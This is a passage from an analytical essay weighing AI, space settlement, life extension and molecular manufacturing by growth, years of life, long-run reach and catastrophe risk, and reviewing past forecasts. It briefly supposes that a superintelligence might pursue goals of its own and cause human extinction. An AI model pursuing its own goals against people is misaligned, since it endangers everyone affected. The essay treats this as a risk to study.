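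Brennan complains that Torres treats people who hold one of these beliefs as if they held all of them. An effective altruist might worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle space. Torres has since said that only people who think we ought to create a new posthuman species count as part of the movement. That answers Brennan, but it makes the shared vision a condition of membership, so the fact that members share it is no longer a discovery.

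The quarrel between Yudkowsky and Andreessen also shows that hoping for a good future doesn't always lead people to expect one. Torres says their two camps, often called doomers and accelerationists, imagine much the same wonderful future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first.

### What a motive can and cannot show

*In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (2017), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, makes the general case against judging forecasts by the people who make them. Alexander was answering a *Boston Review* essay that sorted futurists into four types by whether they were optimists and whether they believed in a singularity. He complained that the essay detailed each type's sex, race and wealth but never gave a reason why a singularity might or might not happen. He compared it to a 1733 novel about life in 1999 in which nothing had changed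 and the news was still mainly about how bad Catholics were.

The essay was a weaker target than Becker's book, which does discuss the technologies. But Alexander did catch a careless grouping in the essay, which counted cryonics, medical breakthroughs and transfusions of young blood as singularity technologies, though none of them has much to do with runaway progress. He concludes his own defence by saying that the goal is to end poverty, disease, death and suffering, and that superintelligence and the rest are not goals in themselves. So, like Anissimov, he defends futurism partly by naming the hope that its technologies share.

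How much should such a hope count against a forecast? Bayes' rule gives a fairly exact answer. It says how far the existence of believers should change someone's estimate that a technology will work:

odds after = odds before × P(belief if it works) / P(belief if it doesn't)

Suppose that, on other evidence, a technology has a 10 percent chance of working, or odds of 1 to 9, and that a community of informed enthusiasts would form 90 percent of the time if the technology were workable but only 30 percent of the time if it weren't. Finding such a community triples the odds to 1 to 3, which is a 25 percent chance. But if people want the technology so badly that the community would form 90 percent of the time either way, finding it leaves the estimate at 10 percent.

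In that case, showing that belief comes from hope lowers the estimate from 25 percent to 10, but cannot lower it to zero, because the other evidence remains. For example, in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* (2021), Susannah Crockford classes the hope of living forever through technology as a secular form of millenarianism, the expectation of a sudden golden age, but she also observes that putting off the decay of cells indefinitely would break no law of physics.

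The overlap between the L5 Society, the Foresight Institute and the Extropians suggests that one circle of people hoped for AI, space settlement, long life and molecular manufacturing. Their enthusiasm for all four should therefore count roughly once. It would be stronger evidence if four groups of specialists had independently concluded that these technologies were coming. Success with one technology also shouldn't make the others look more likely merely because the same people predicted them. AI's progress since 2007 has vindicated some of the circle's confidence in AI, but it provides very little evidence about whether desktop factories can work.

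The best response is to look for evidence that would convince someone who didn't share the hope. An AI would have to succeed at work that outsiders set and check. A treatment for ageing would have to work in controlled trials, and a space settlement would have to support itself without deliveries from Earth. For molecular manufacturing, someone would have to build the assembler Drexler proposed and show that it can make something.

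### Two opposite reasons to distrust the list

Some people think the grouping reflects a shared hope, while others think AI is the source of the other three technologies. Neither group thinks a technology's place on the list is evidence about when or whether it will arrive.

If a shared hope unites AI, space travel, life extension and molecular manufacturing, each needs its own evidence, and progress in AI is no reason to expect longer lives unless someone can show how it would lead to them. If AI would produce the other three, their prospects are partly linked, and the pace of AI progress may be the best evidence about all of them. Becker considers "technology will handle the rest" the part of the creed most in need of proof, while Bostrom's main conclusion was something like it. A drug that slowed human ageing, developed without much help from AI, would be important news if only hope linked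 the technologies, but if AI were the source of the others, it would mostly mean that the drug had arrived a little before AI would have produced one.

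## How large the effects of each technology could be

Muehlhauser could show how large the industrial revolution was without choosing a single measure, because income, life expectancy, energy use and war-making capacity all rose sharply at roughly the same time. AI, space settlement, life extension and molecular manufacturing would probably not change all of these together. A drug that stopped ageing could add centuries to a life while barely changing output per person. A self-supporting colony on Mars might not improve anyone's income or health on Earth but still matter enormously in a million years. Judging whether the four are of "comparable magnitude" therefore requires choosing a measure first.

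The size of a technology's effects can reasonably be measured by economic growth, years of life gained, long-run reach or risk of catastrophe, and each measure captures something that the others miss. Assuming that the radical form of each technology works makes it easier to compare them on equal terms.

### Economic growth

Small differences in growth rates soon become large differences in wealth. An economy that grows by a fraction g each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is 35 years at 2 percent and 2.6 years at 30 percent. After 25 years, the slower economy has grown by 64 percent, while the faster one is about 700 times its original size. The economist Charles Jones (2026) notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that the US has grown at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. World output per person rose nearly tenfold in the twentieth century, the steepest part of Muehlhauser's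 charts, but that is only about 2.3 percent a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define explosive growth as 30 percent a year or more, about ten times the usual rate. They give three reasons why AI able to do most human work might cause it. All three depend on the fact that AI, unlike people, could be manufactured.

AI could have a large effect partly because it could restart a loop between output and ideas. Every power station can use a better turbine design at once, so an economy with twice as many workers and machines, and more ideas, should more than double its output. For most of history, higher output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke down around 1900, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. If AI could replace workers, higher output would again pay for more workers, because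 more AI systems could be built or run.

Erdil and Besiroglu express this in a simple model:

Y = A × K^β

Here Y is output, A is productivity, which depends on ideas, and K is everything an economy can build, including AI workers. The exponent β measures how strongly output responds to K. Because ideas get harder to find, Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate from US data and assume that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by only about 25 percent (an exponent of 0.32). Growth keeps accelerating if the two exponents add up to more than 1, so β must exceed 0.68. Doubling the machines and AI workers would then need to raise output by just over 60 percent, which is not a demanding condition.

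Another reason is that AI workers might be cheap enough to multiply quickly even without new ideas. Using an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that hardware to match one worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 chip prices. In their model, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could then grow by more than 30 percent a year. The result depends heavily on that estimate. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, each AI worker costs $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. But the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, which would cancel out a tenfold error in a little over eight years. The calculation also leaves out robot bodies, and an industrial welding robot costs around $100,000.

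Their last reason is a one-time jump. Suppose AI does an almost unlimited amount of work on most tasks, and people move to the fraction f that it can't do cheaply. Output then rises by a factor of

f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number that measures how much the tasks depend on one another. For ρ = −1, which lies within the range of published estimates, the factor is simply 1/f². If a tenth of tasks remain, output rises a hundredfold. That would count as explosive growth if it happened within about 17 years, but spread over 50 years it would average less than 10 percent a year.

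Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to the idea that automation could cause explosive economic growth, including regulation and shortages of land and energy, and found none of them decisive. They estimated about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century, but warned against placing much confidence in that figure.

The main objection is that some tasks will hold back the rest. Charles Jones calls these tasks weak links, and points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. The formula for the one-time jump shows why. With ρ = −1, automating a tenth of all tasks raises output by 23 percent, and automating half raises it fourfold. Automating nine tenths raises it a hundredfold, and most of that gain comes after half the tasks are already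 automated.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, tested this idea against the history of key sectors of the US economy. They found that, task by task, machines' productivity had grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore raises productivity mainly by moving tasks to machines, which improve rapidly, but productivity still grows slowly in the tasks that people keep. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), their paper suggests that output will be 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

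Those figures depend heavily on how fast automation proceeds. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, and argues that even this is too low because they assume automation will come too late. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Both sides accept that bottlenecks exist and mostly disagree about how quickly AI will remove them. Forecasts vary widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites both an estimate based on the economist Daron Acemoglu's work, in which AI adds 0.12 percent a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion that growth could reach 30 percent by the end of this decade.

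The AI boom has had a small effect on US GDP so far. Americans now spend about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, on building and equipping data centres. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate that the boom in data centres has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the money goes on imports. Including the effect of the accompanying stock market gains brings the estimate to 0.6 percent. The true effect may be larger, because the model tends to show small responses, as Furman warns in *What If?*.

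These estimates cover spending on AI, not gains from using it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI's effect on productivity growth also appears small so far. In an interview reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng, 2026), Furman's best guess is that growth in output per hour will rise from 1.5 percent a year to about 2.5 percent, not the 10 percent some people in Silicon Valley hope for. That would still double output per hour in 28 years instead of 47.

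The Space Foundation, a US non-profit, estimates that the world's space economy totalled $613 billion in 2024, about 0.5% of world output. That is less than the US now spends on data centres and their equipment. But the space economy consists largely of satellites, the services and equipment that rely on them, and government programmes, so its size is a poor guide to what settling space would be worth.

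Molecular manufacturing contributes nothing to the economy yet, but it could grow very fast if it worked. Ben Snodin's *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (2022) describes a version that would matter economically. Products would cost at most $1,000 per kilogram, and each kilogram of machinery would make a kilogram of products in three days or less. If those products could be more machinery, capacity would double every three days and grow a thousandfold in a month. But without AI, people would still have to design products, care for patients and teach children, which would limit growth. Cheap factories alone would probably not keep the whole economy growing at 30 percent a year.

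Life extension would do less for growth. About half of all Americans have jobs, so even if ageing ended and everyone worked, output per person would roughly double only once, while ordinary growth doubles it every 35 years.

### Years of life

GDP growth figures exclude the value of longer lives, one of the largest gains of the past. *Ten commandments for the future of ageing research in the UK* cites an estimate by the economists Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel that the rise in American life expectancy over the twentieth century was worth more than $1.2 million per person. Ranking the technologies by years of life gained instead would put life extension first almost by definition.

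If people stopped ageing and their risk of death stayed at 1 in 1,000 every year, they would live for another 1,000 years on average, for the same reason that it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, reaches about the same figure by holding a person's risk at that of a 20-year-old. Half would die within 693 years, and 37 percent would still be alive after 1,000. Most would die in accidents, by violence or from the diseases that already kill young adults. Preventing these deaths would become far more valuable than it is now, because halving the yearly risk would add another 1,000 years to the average.

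This would far exceed anything medicine has done so far, including the roughly 36 years of life expectancy that Muehlhauser found the world had gained by 2000. Eliminating cancer would add only about 2.2 years, according to a projection cited in *Extracellular Matrix Dynamics as an Emerging yet Understudied Hallmark of Aging*, because people saved from cancer would soon die of something else. Slowing ageing would reduce the risk of many causes of death at once.

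In *The economic value of targeting aging*, Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021) estimated the monetary value of slower ageing, which allows longer life to be compared with economic growth. They started from the value of a statistical life, a figure governments use to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths, and set it at an average of $11.5 million for Americans aged 25 to 65. They then modelled how people decide how much to work, spend and rest, given how long and how healthily they expect to live, and used the model to calculate how much people would pay for various improvements.

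The cases are named after fictional characters. The Struldbruggs in *Gulliver's Travels* never die but keep getting frailer, and a 60-year-old would pay about $258,000 for one extra year of life in that condition. Dorian Gray stays youthful until he dies, and the same person would pay about $537,000 for an extra year of good health with no change in lifespan. Peter Pan stands for slower ageing, which improves health and lengthens life. Slowing ageing enough to add one year to life expectancy would be worth about $379,000 to a 60-year-old.

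Scott and colleagues added up these values for all Americans, including those not yet born. They put the total value of a slowdown at $38 trillion if it raised life expectancy by one year and $367 trillion if it raised it by ten. At 2 percent interest, the ten-year gain is worth $7.2 trillion a year, or about a third of US GDP in 2019. An economy growing at an ordinary 2 percent a year takes about 15 years to grow by a third, while one growing at 30 percent would take just over one year. On this measure, ten more years of life would be worth a great deal, but much less than a long period of explosive growth.

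The dollar totals are uncertain. An earlier study valued a slowdown in aging that added 2.2 years at $7.1 trillion for people over 51. Scott and colleagues still got $21 trillion after adjusting their method to make the two estimates more comparable. They attribute the remaining gap to the earlier study's assumption that the improvement would arrive gradually. *International gains to achieving healthy longevity*, a follow-up by Scott, Ashwin and colleagues, estimates that one extra year is worth about 4 to 5 percent of GDP annually across a range of countries, similar to their US figure.

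Their method also values later years less because they are further away. For a newborn, the first extra year from slower ageing is worth about $179,000 and the thirtieth $91,000. A 1,000-year life therefore looks less impressive when measured in dollars than in years. Someone who thinks a year of healthy life in 2500 matters as much as a year now should prefer to measure in years.

Estimating the value of a treatment also doesn't show that the treatment exists. Scott and colleagues valued the diabetes drug metformin by assuming that it delays several diseases of old age. In their model, newborns gained almost three years if they began taking it at 75. But the evidence for this delay came from a single study of 41,204 men with diabetes, and Scott and colleagues noted that large trials had yet to confirm it.

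AI and molecular manufacturing would add years to people's lives only through medicine, by finding treatments or by repairing cells as Drexler imagined. Space settlement would not directly lengthen anyone's life, but it could make room for far more lives, which a measure of years per person would not count.

### Long-run reach

Reach is the amount of matter, energy and time that a civilisation could eventually use. Space settlement has a clear advantage in reach because Earth intercepts only a tiny part of the Sun's light. At Earth's distance from the Sun, d, which is about 150 million kilometres, that light has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth, whose radius r is about 6,400 kilometres, blocks a disc with an area of πr². The ratio of these areas is 4(d/r)², so the Sun gives out about 2.2 billion times as much energy as Earth receives.

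If energy use started at the amount of sunlight Earth receives and grew by 2 percent a year, it would reach the Sun's full output in about 1,090 years. At 30 percent a year, it would take 82 years. Becker's figure of 1,350 years is longer mainly because he starts from the energy people use now, which is much less than the sunlight Earth receives.

Other stars would not keep growth going for long. Nothing travels faster than light, so at best a civilisation could settle a sphere whose radius grew at a constant speed v. Its volume after t years would be

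V = (4/3)π(vt)³

so the volume would grow at a yearly rate of 3/t, whatever the speed. That is 3 percent after 100 years, 2 percent after 150 and 0.3 percent after 1,000. Between the years 1,000 and 2,000, the sphere would become eight times larger, while an economy growing at 2 percent would become about 400 million times larger. The economy could pull ahead for a while by getting more value from each unit of energy, but not by settling new stars fast enough. Space settlement thus offers an enormous stock of resources, but it cannot sustain exponential growth.

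The resources in space could matter more than anything on Earth. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many possible lives are lost by delaying space settlement. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10^13 stars, and that a civilisation with molecular manufacturing could build computers around each star that performed 10^42 operations per second. If simulating a human mind takes 10^17 operations per second, the supercluster could run 10^38 minds at once. If each life lasts a century, delaying settlement by a century would lose 10^38 possible lives, or about 10^29 every second.

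People who doubt that a computer could have a mind can use Bostrom's more cautious figure. He supposed that each star could support 10 billion ordinary humans. The supercluster could then support 10^23, and each second of delay would lose more than 10 trillion possible lives. *Superintelligence 8* summarises Bostrom's later estimate of 10^58 simulated lives across everything that humanity might reach.

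Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, should put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of developing the technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the possible well-being, while extinction would lose all of it. If the future would last a billion years, 1 percent of it is 10 million years, so he estimated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Later writers have mostly shared his view that failure matters more than delay. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *astronomical waste*, they often use the phrase for the loss from never expanding at all.

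The argument relies on counting people who might never exist. Someone who cares only about people who are alive now or will exist anyway has no reason to count the 10^29 lives as a loss. Bostrom thinks supporters of this view would have to balance safety against speed, because people alive now could benefit from settlement only if they survived long enough to see it. They would need life extension to do that. Utilitarians who count everyone equally would care little about which people live in the settlements.

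Discounting, which gives lives less weight the further in the future they are, can also change the result. Bostrom thinks his conclusion would survive some discounting. But the nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so people could not reach it for at least 2.5 million years. A steady discount of even 2 percent a year would reduce the value of lives there to practically nothing, however many there were. Astronomical numbers should therefore persuade only someone who thinks a life millions of years from now matters almost as much as a life today.

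The ranking also depends on whether simulated minds count. By Bostrom's estimates, computers surrounding one star could run 10^25 minds, a hundred times the number of biological humans who could live in a settled supercluster of 10 trillion stars. If simulated minds count, molecular manufacturing and computers that run minds could therefore support a larger population in this solar system than people in ordinary bodies could reach by settling the whole supercluster. Otherwise, interstellar settlement is the only way to reach populations on this scale.

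AI could also determine what the resources gained through space expansion are used for, even though it would not itself create more of them. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom imagines machine-built infrastructure spreading outwards from Earth as a sphere, and observes that the lives inside it, if any, would depend on how the expansion began. A superintelligence that controlled the expansion might fill the sphere with flourishing people or leave it without anything of value.

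### Risk of catastrophe

The economy could grow steadily right up to a sudden disaster. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes Yudkowsky's main expectation, which is that the economy will keep growing by about 5 percent a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". Anyone who shares that fear should compare the four technologies by how likely they are to kill people.

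*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) asked people at a conference in Oxford to guess the chances of various disasters before 2100. The table gives the median answers for AI and nanotechnology, with engineered pandemics for comparison.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
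| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |

Nanotechnology weapons and AI thus tied as the most likely causes of extinction, but the participants thought the weapons were more likely than AI to cause a smaller disaster. The median chance of AI causing a billion deaths was the same as the median chance of it causing extinction, which suggests that many participants expected an AI disaster of that size to kill everyone.

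The survey was informal, and people who attend a conference on catastrophe may worry more than most. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, some of which might have meant zero. They advised readers to treat the results with caution.

Later surveys of AI have produced similar or lower figures, depending on who answered. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the median researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and people with strong forecasting records put it at 0.38 percent, even after the two groups had exchanged arguments. All of these estimates were made before the AI of 2026 existed.

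More recent writers on nanotechnology tend not to estimate the chance of extinction. Snodin guesses that there is a 20 to 70 percent chance that advanced nanotechnology is feasible. He thinks that if it arrived within 20 years and before transformative AI, there would be about a 70 percent chance of very dramatic effects, good or bad. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* also leaves open whether developing the technology would be good or bad overall. So does *atomically precise manufacturing*, a review by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

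Snodin's guesses make the 2008 estimate of a 5 percent risk of extinction from nanotechnology weapons look high. If the technology has an even chance of being feasible, and an even chance of arriving by 2110 if it is, the chance of having it by 2100 is below 25 percent. For the overall risk to be 5 percent, the weapons would have to kill everyone in more than one in five of the cases where the technology existed. That is possible, but it is a much stronger claim than the 5 percent figure suggests.

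The dangers also arise in different ways. In *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, Phoenix and Treder (2008) trace the danger of molecular manufacturing mainly to its availability and misuse. For example, Snodin suggests that ordinary people might gain the means to make nuclear weapons or dangerous pathogens, and that governments might build something worse. But governments might instead replace their present weapons with ones that are more useful to them and less likely to kill everyone. 80,000 Hours adds that better medicine could help people withstand pandemics.

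People could misuse AI too, but a superintelligence might also pursue goals of its own. Production depends on a chain of tasks, and speeding up one task does little while others remain slow, so these weak links delay the economic benefits of AI. In the working-paper version of his essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones warns that they may also bring the dangers forward, because breaking one link can destroy the whole chain. An AI that was superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI made everyone rich.

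The 2008 survey does not mention life extension, and it mentions space travel only in participants' suggestion that probes might bring back dangerous organisms. A space settlement that could survive without Earth might protect humanity from a pandemic or a nuclear war. It would offer less protection from a hostile superintelligence, which could presumably build rockets to reach it.

How bad a 5 percent risk of extinction is depends on whether future people count. In 2003 Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each living person. A 5 percent chance of extinction is therefore an expected loss of about two years per person, so a treatment that slowed ageing and gave each person ten more years would outweigh it. For someone who also counts all future people, the same risk outweighs any benefit to those alive now.

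The risk of catastrophe also limits how much life extension could achieve. Participants in the 2008 survey put the overall risk of extinction by 2100 at 19 percent, or about 1 in 440 a year. If that risk continued indefinitely, people who had stopped ageing would live another 300 years on average instead of 1,000.

### How the ranking changes

AI ranks first for economic growth, and life extension ranks first for years of life added. Space settlement ranks first for reach, unless simulated minds count. AI and molecular manufacturing tied for extinction risk in 2008 estimates, but the case for ranking AI first is stronger now because AI is advancing quickly and molecular manufacturing still does not exist. These rankings assume the radical form of each technology and count only direct effects, so they leave out the possibility that AI would bring about the other three.

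| Technology | Economic growth | Years of life | Long-run reach | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Largest: perhaps 30% a year or more, if few weak links remain | Small, except through medicine | Could decide how a civilisation uses its resources | Largest: estimates of extinction risk mostly run from 0.4% to 5% |
| Molecular manufacturing | Large, but human work would limit it | Large if cell repair machines worked | Large: computers around one star might run 10^25 minds | Large: 5% for extinction in 2008, with few later estimates |
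| Life extension | Modest: output per person might double once | Largest: about 1,000 more years on average | Small, though it might let people alive now see the results | Small |
| Space settlement | Small at first, and unable to sustain exponential growth | None directly, but room for many more people | Largest: 2.2 billion times Earth's sunlight, then other stars | Small, and it might reduce some risks |

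## How far off each technology is, and how past forecasts fared

Forecasters have put dates on all four technologies, and many of those dates have passed without the promised results. Sometimes nobody knew how to do what the forecaster promised. Other times engineers had a fairly good idea how to do it, but nobody paid for the work. A government can fix that second problem within a year by providing the money, but it can't produce a discovery on demand.

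### AI: decades too early, then too late

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new mathematical theorem. It took until 1996 for a program to prove the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov a year later. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Minsky expected researchers to solve most of the problem of creating AI within a generation. The ultraintelligent machine that Good forecast was not built in the twentieth century either.

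Early AI programs did well on small puzzles with clear rules, and many researchers expected the same methods to work on larger problems. But with ten options at every step, there are 1,000 possible sequences after three steps and 10 billion after ten. The mathematician James Lighthill stressed this combinatorial explosion in a 1973 report, and the British government then cut most of its support for AI research. Another boom ended in the late 1980s, when companies found that programs built from experts' hand-written rules were expensive to maintain and failed in unfamiliar situations.

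Recently, though, most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but still expected too little. In December 2024, more than 1,000 of them estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, with a median answer of about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI, to the prize problem on the equations of fluid flow.

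Todd expected faster progress than most people did but was still too cautious. Todd predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard math problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94 percent by September. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd had assumed it would partly return to its old pace. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

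Forecasters did better in other reviews. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. The clear miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where models beat the median forecast by 20 percentage points. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Most forecasters, including Todd, were also right that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and the recent surprises have mainly been about what models can do.

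METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has the most widely quoted measure of progress. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then find the length of task that a model completes half the time. This "time horizon" was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate continued, the horizon after t months would be

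H = 27 × 2^(t/3.6) hours

It would reach a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) in nine or ten months, and a year of work (about 2,000 hours) in roughly 22 months, in autumn 2028.

The trend is easier to measure than the horizon itself. METR's estimates depend on how long tasks take people, and researchers have to guess the times for some of the longest tasks because nobody has finished them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. But a consistent error as large as the differences between individual people would make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. Equal multiples of task length are also not equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from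 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Even people close to the data struggle to forecast it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, recalls guessing in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, up from about five, and Cotra thought the guess was much too low. The November figure was 27 hours, close to the January guess, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

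A more damaging criticism is that tidy test tasks exaggerate what models can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time in projections based on METR's trend and in figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the gap stayed the same, AI's performance on real work would trail the projections by only about 18 months. But Naam finds that the gap is widening. If so, performance on real work is also improving more slowly than projected, and 2028 is much too early for AI to handle a year-long project.

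Researchers can now identify judgement as the obstacle. Developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can quickly tell success from failure. It is harder to apply to choosing a research question, since it may take years to show that a choice was good. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 had improved substantially on checkable tasks, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

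It is unclear how long this obstacle will last. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises another METR report, which estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. AI able to do most work that people do at a computer could therefore plausibly arrive within a few years. Nobody has a comparable trend for superintelligence, because METR measures tasks by how long people take to do them, and that can't be measured for tasks no person can do.

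### Space settlement: many dates, no landings

O'Neill's dates of 1988 and 2008 passed without even a model colony. The plan relied on cheap launches, and NASA had once hoped to fly the Space Shuttle about 50 times a year. The Shuttle flew nine times in 1985, its busiest year. Forecasts for Mars have done no better, although they predicted only a visit.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Promised event |
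|---|---|---|
| Wernher von Braun, rocket engineer | 1969 | People on Mars in 1982 |
| US President George H. W. Bush | 1990 | People on Mars by 2019 |
| Elon Musk | 2016 | People on Mars in 2025 |
| Elon Musk | 2024 | First crewed flight to Mars in 2028 |

Nobody has travelled to Mars, and nobody has landed on the Moon since 1972. In January 2025, Musk called the Moon "a distraction" and planned to go straight to Mars, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Musk says SpaceX shifting focus to 'self-growing city' on moon*. In February 2026, he said SpaceX would build a city on the Moon first. He thought this was possible in less than ten years, while a city on Mars would take more than twenty. *Musk Embraces the Moon* puts the first flights to Mars about five to seven years away under the new plan, and notes that SpaceX had repeatedly delayed Starship's orbital flights and a test of moving fuel between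 ships in space.

SpaceX has since made progress with Starship, the rocket it wants to use for both destinations. According to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026), Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026. On the next flight, in November, the spacecraft released 26 satellites, spent more than 20 hours in space and returned to the launch tower, whose mechanical arms caught it. The booster missed its planned catch and came down in the Gulf of Mexico. If SpaceX can reuse both parts quickly, launches should become much cheaper. But Greenwood (2026) points out in *What Elon Musk’s SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions* that the catch didn't prove the spacecraft could fly again soon. SpaceX also still has to master refuelling in orbit.

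Distance will slow progress even with a reliable rocket. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Abandons Mars Priority* (2026) quotes Musk explaining that he chose the Moon because ships can leave for it every ten days and arrive two days later, while ships to Mars can leave only once every 26 months and take six months to get there. At that rate, there would be only nine chances to fly to Mars in twenty years. If a water recycler failed in an unexpected way, engineers could need more than two years to deliver a better one.

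Settlers would also have to cope with radiation. Earth's magnetic field and thick atmosphere block most cosmic rays, but Mars has only a thin atmosphere and no global magnetic field. Scientists used measurements from NASA's Curiosity rover to estimate that a return trip with about 500 days on the surface would give each astronaut a dose of roughly 1 sievert, which exceeds NASA's career limit of 0.6 sieverts. People living on the open surface would exceed that limit in about two and a half years. Several metres of soil would stop most of the radiation, so settlers could protect themselves by living mostly underground.

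The soil contains about half a percent perchlorates, salts that interfere with the thyroid gland. These salts dissolve in water, so settlers could wash them out before growing food if they had enough water and working equipment.

Closed life support, which recycles air, water and waste and grows all the food, is a harder problem. Equipment on the International Space Station recovers about 98 percent of the crew's water, but their food still comes from Earth. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2, a large complex of greenhouses in Arizona, for two years. Microbes in the rich soil used oxygen faster than the plants replaced it, and its share of the air fell from 21 percent to about 14 percent. The managers had to pump more in, which nobody could do on Mars. Another unknown is whether children could develop normally in Martian gravity, which is 38 percent of Earth's.

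Becker's case against Mars settlement in *More Everything Forever* rests on conditions like these. He argues that Earth was a better place to live just after the asteroid impact that killed off the dinosaurs than Mars is now, because some mammals survived the impact and none could survive outdoors on Mars for more than a few minutes. This is a strong objection to settling Mars as a refuge, since a shelter on a ruined Earth would still have air, gravity and water. It is a weaker argument that settlement is impossible. Engineers have at least partial solutions to radiation and toxic soil, but they have yet to show that a small settlement could feed itself and make its own spare parts, and the health effects of low gravity might have no cure.

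### Life extension: wrong in both directions

In 2004 Aubrey de Grey, a British researcher on ageing, suggested that the first person to live to 1,000 might already be 60. That person would now be about 82. De Grey thought that early treatments would keep people alive long enough to benefit from better ones. He used the term "longevity escape velocity" for the point at which remaining life expectancy grows by more than a year every year. By 2021 he gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2036.

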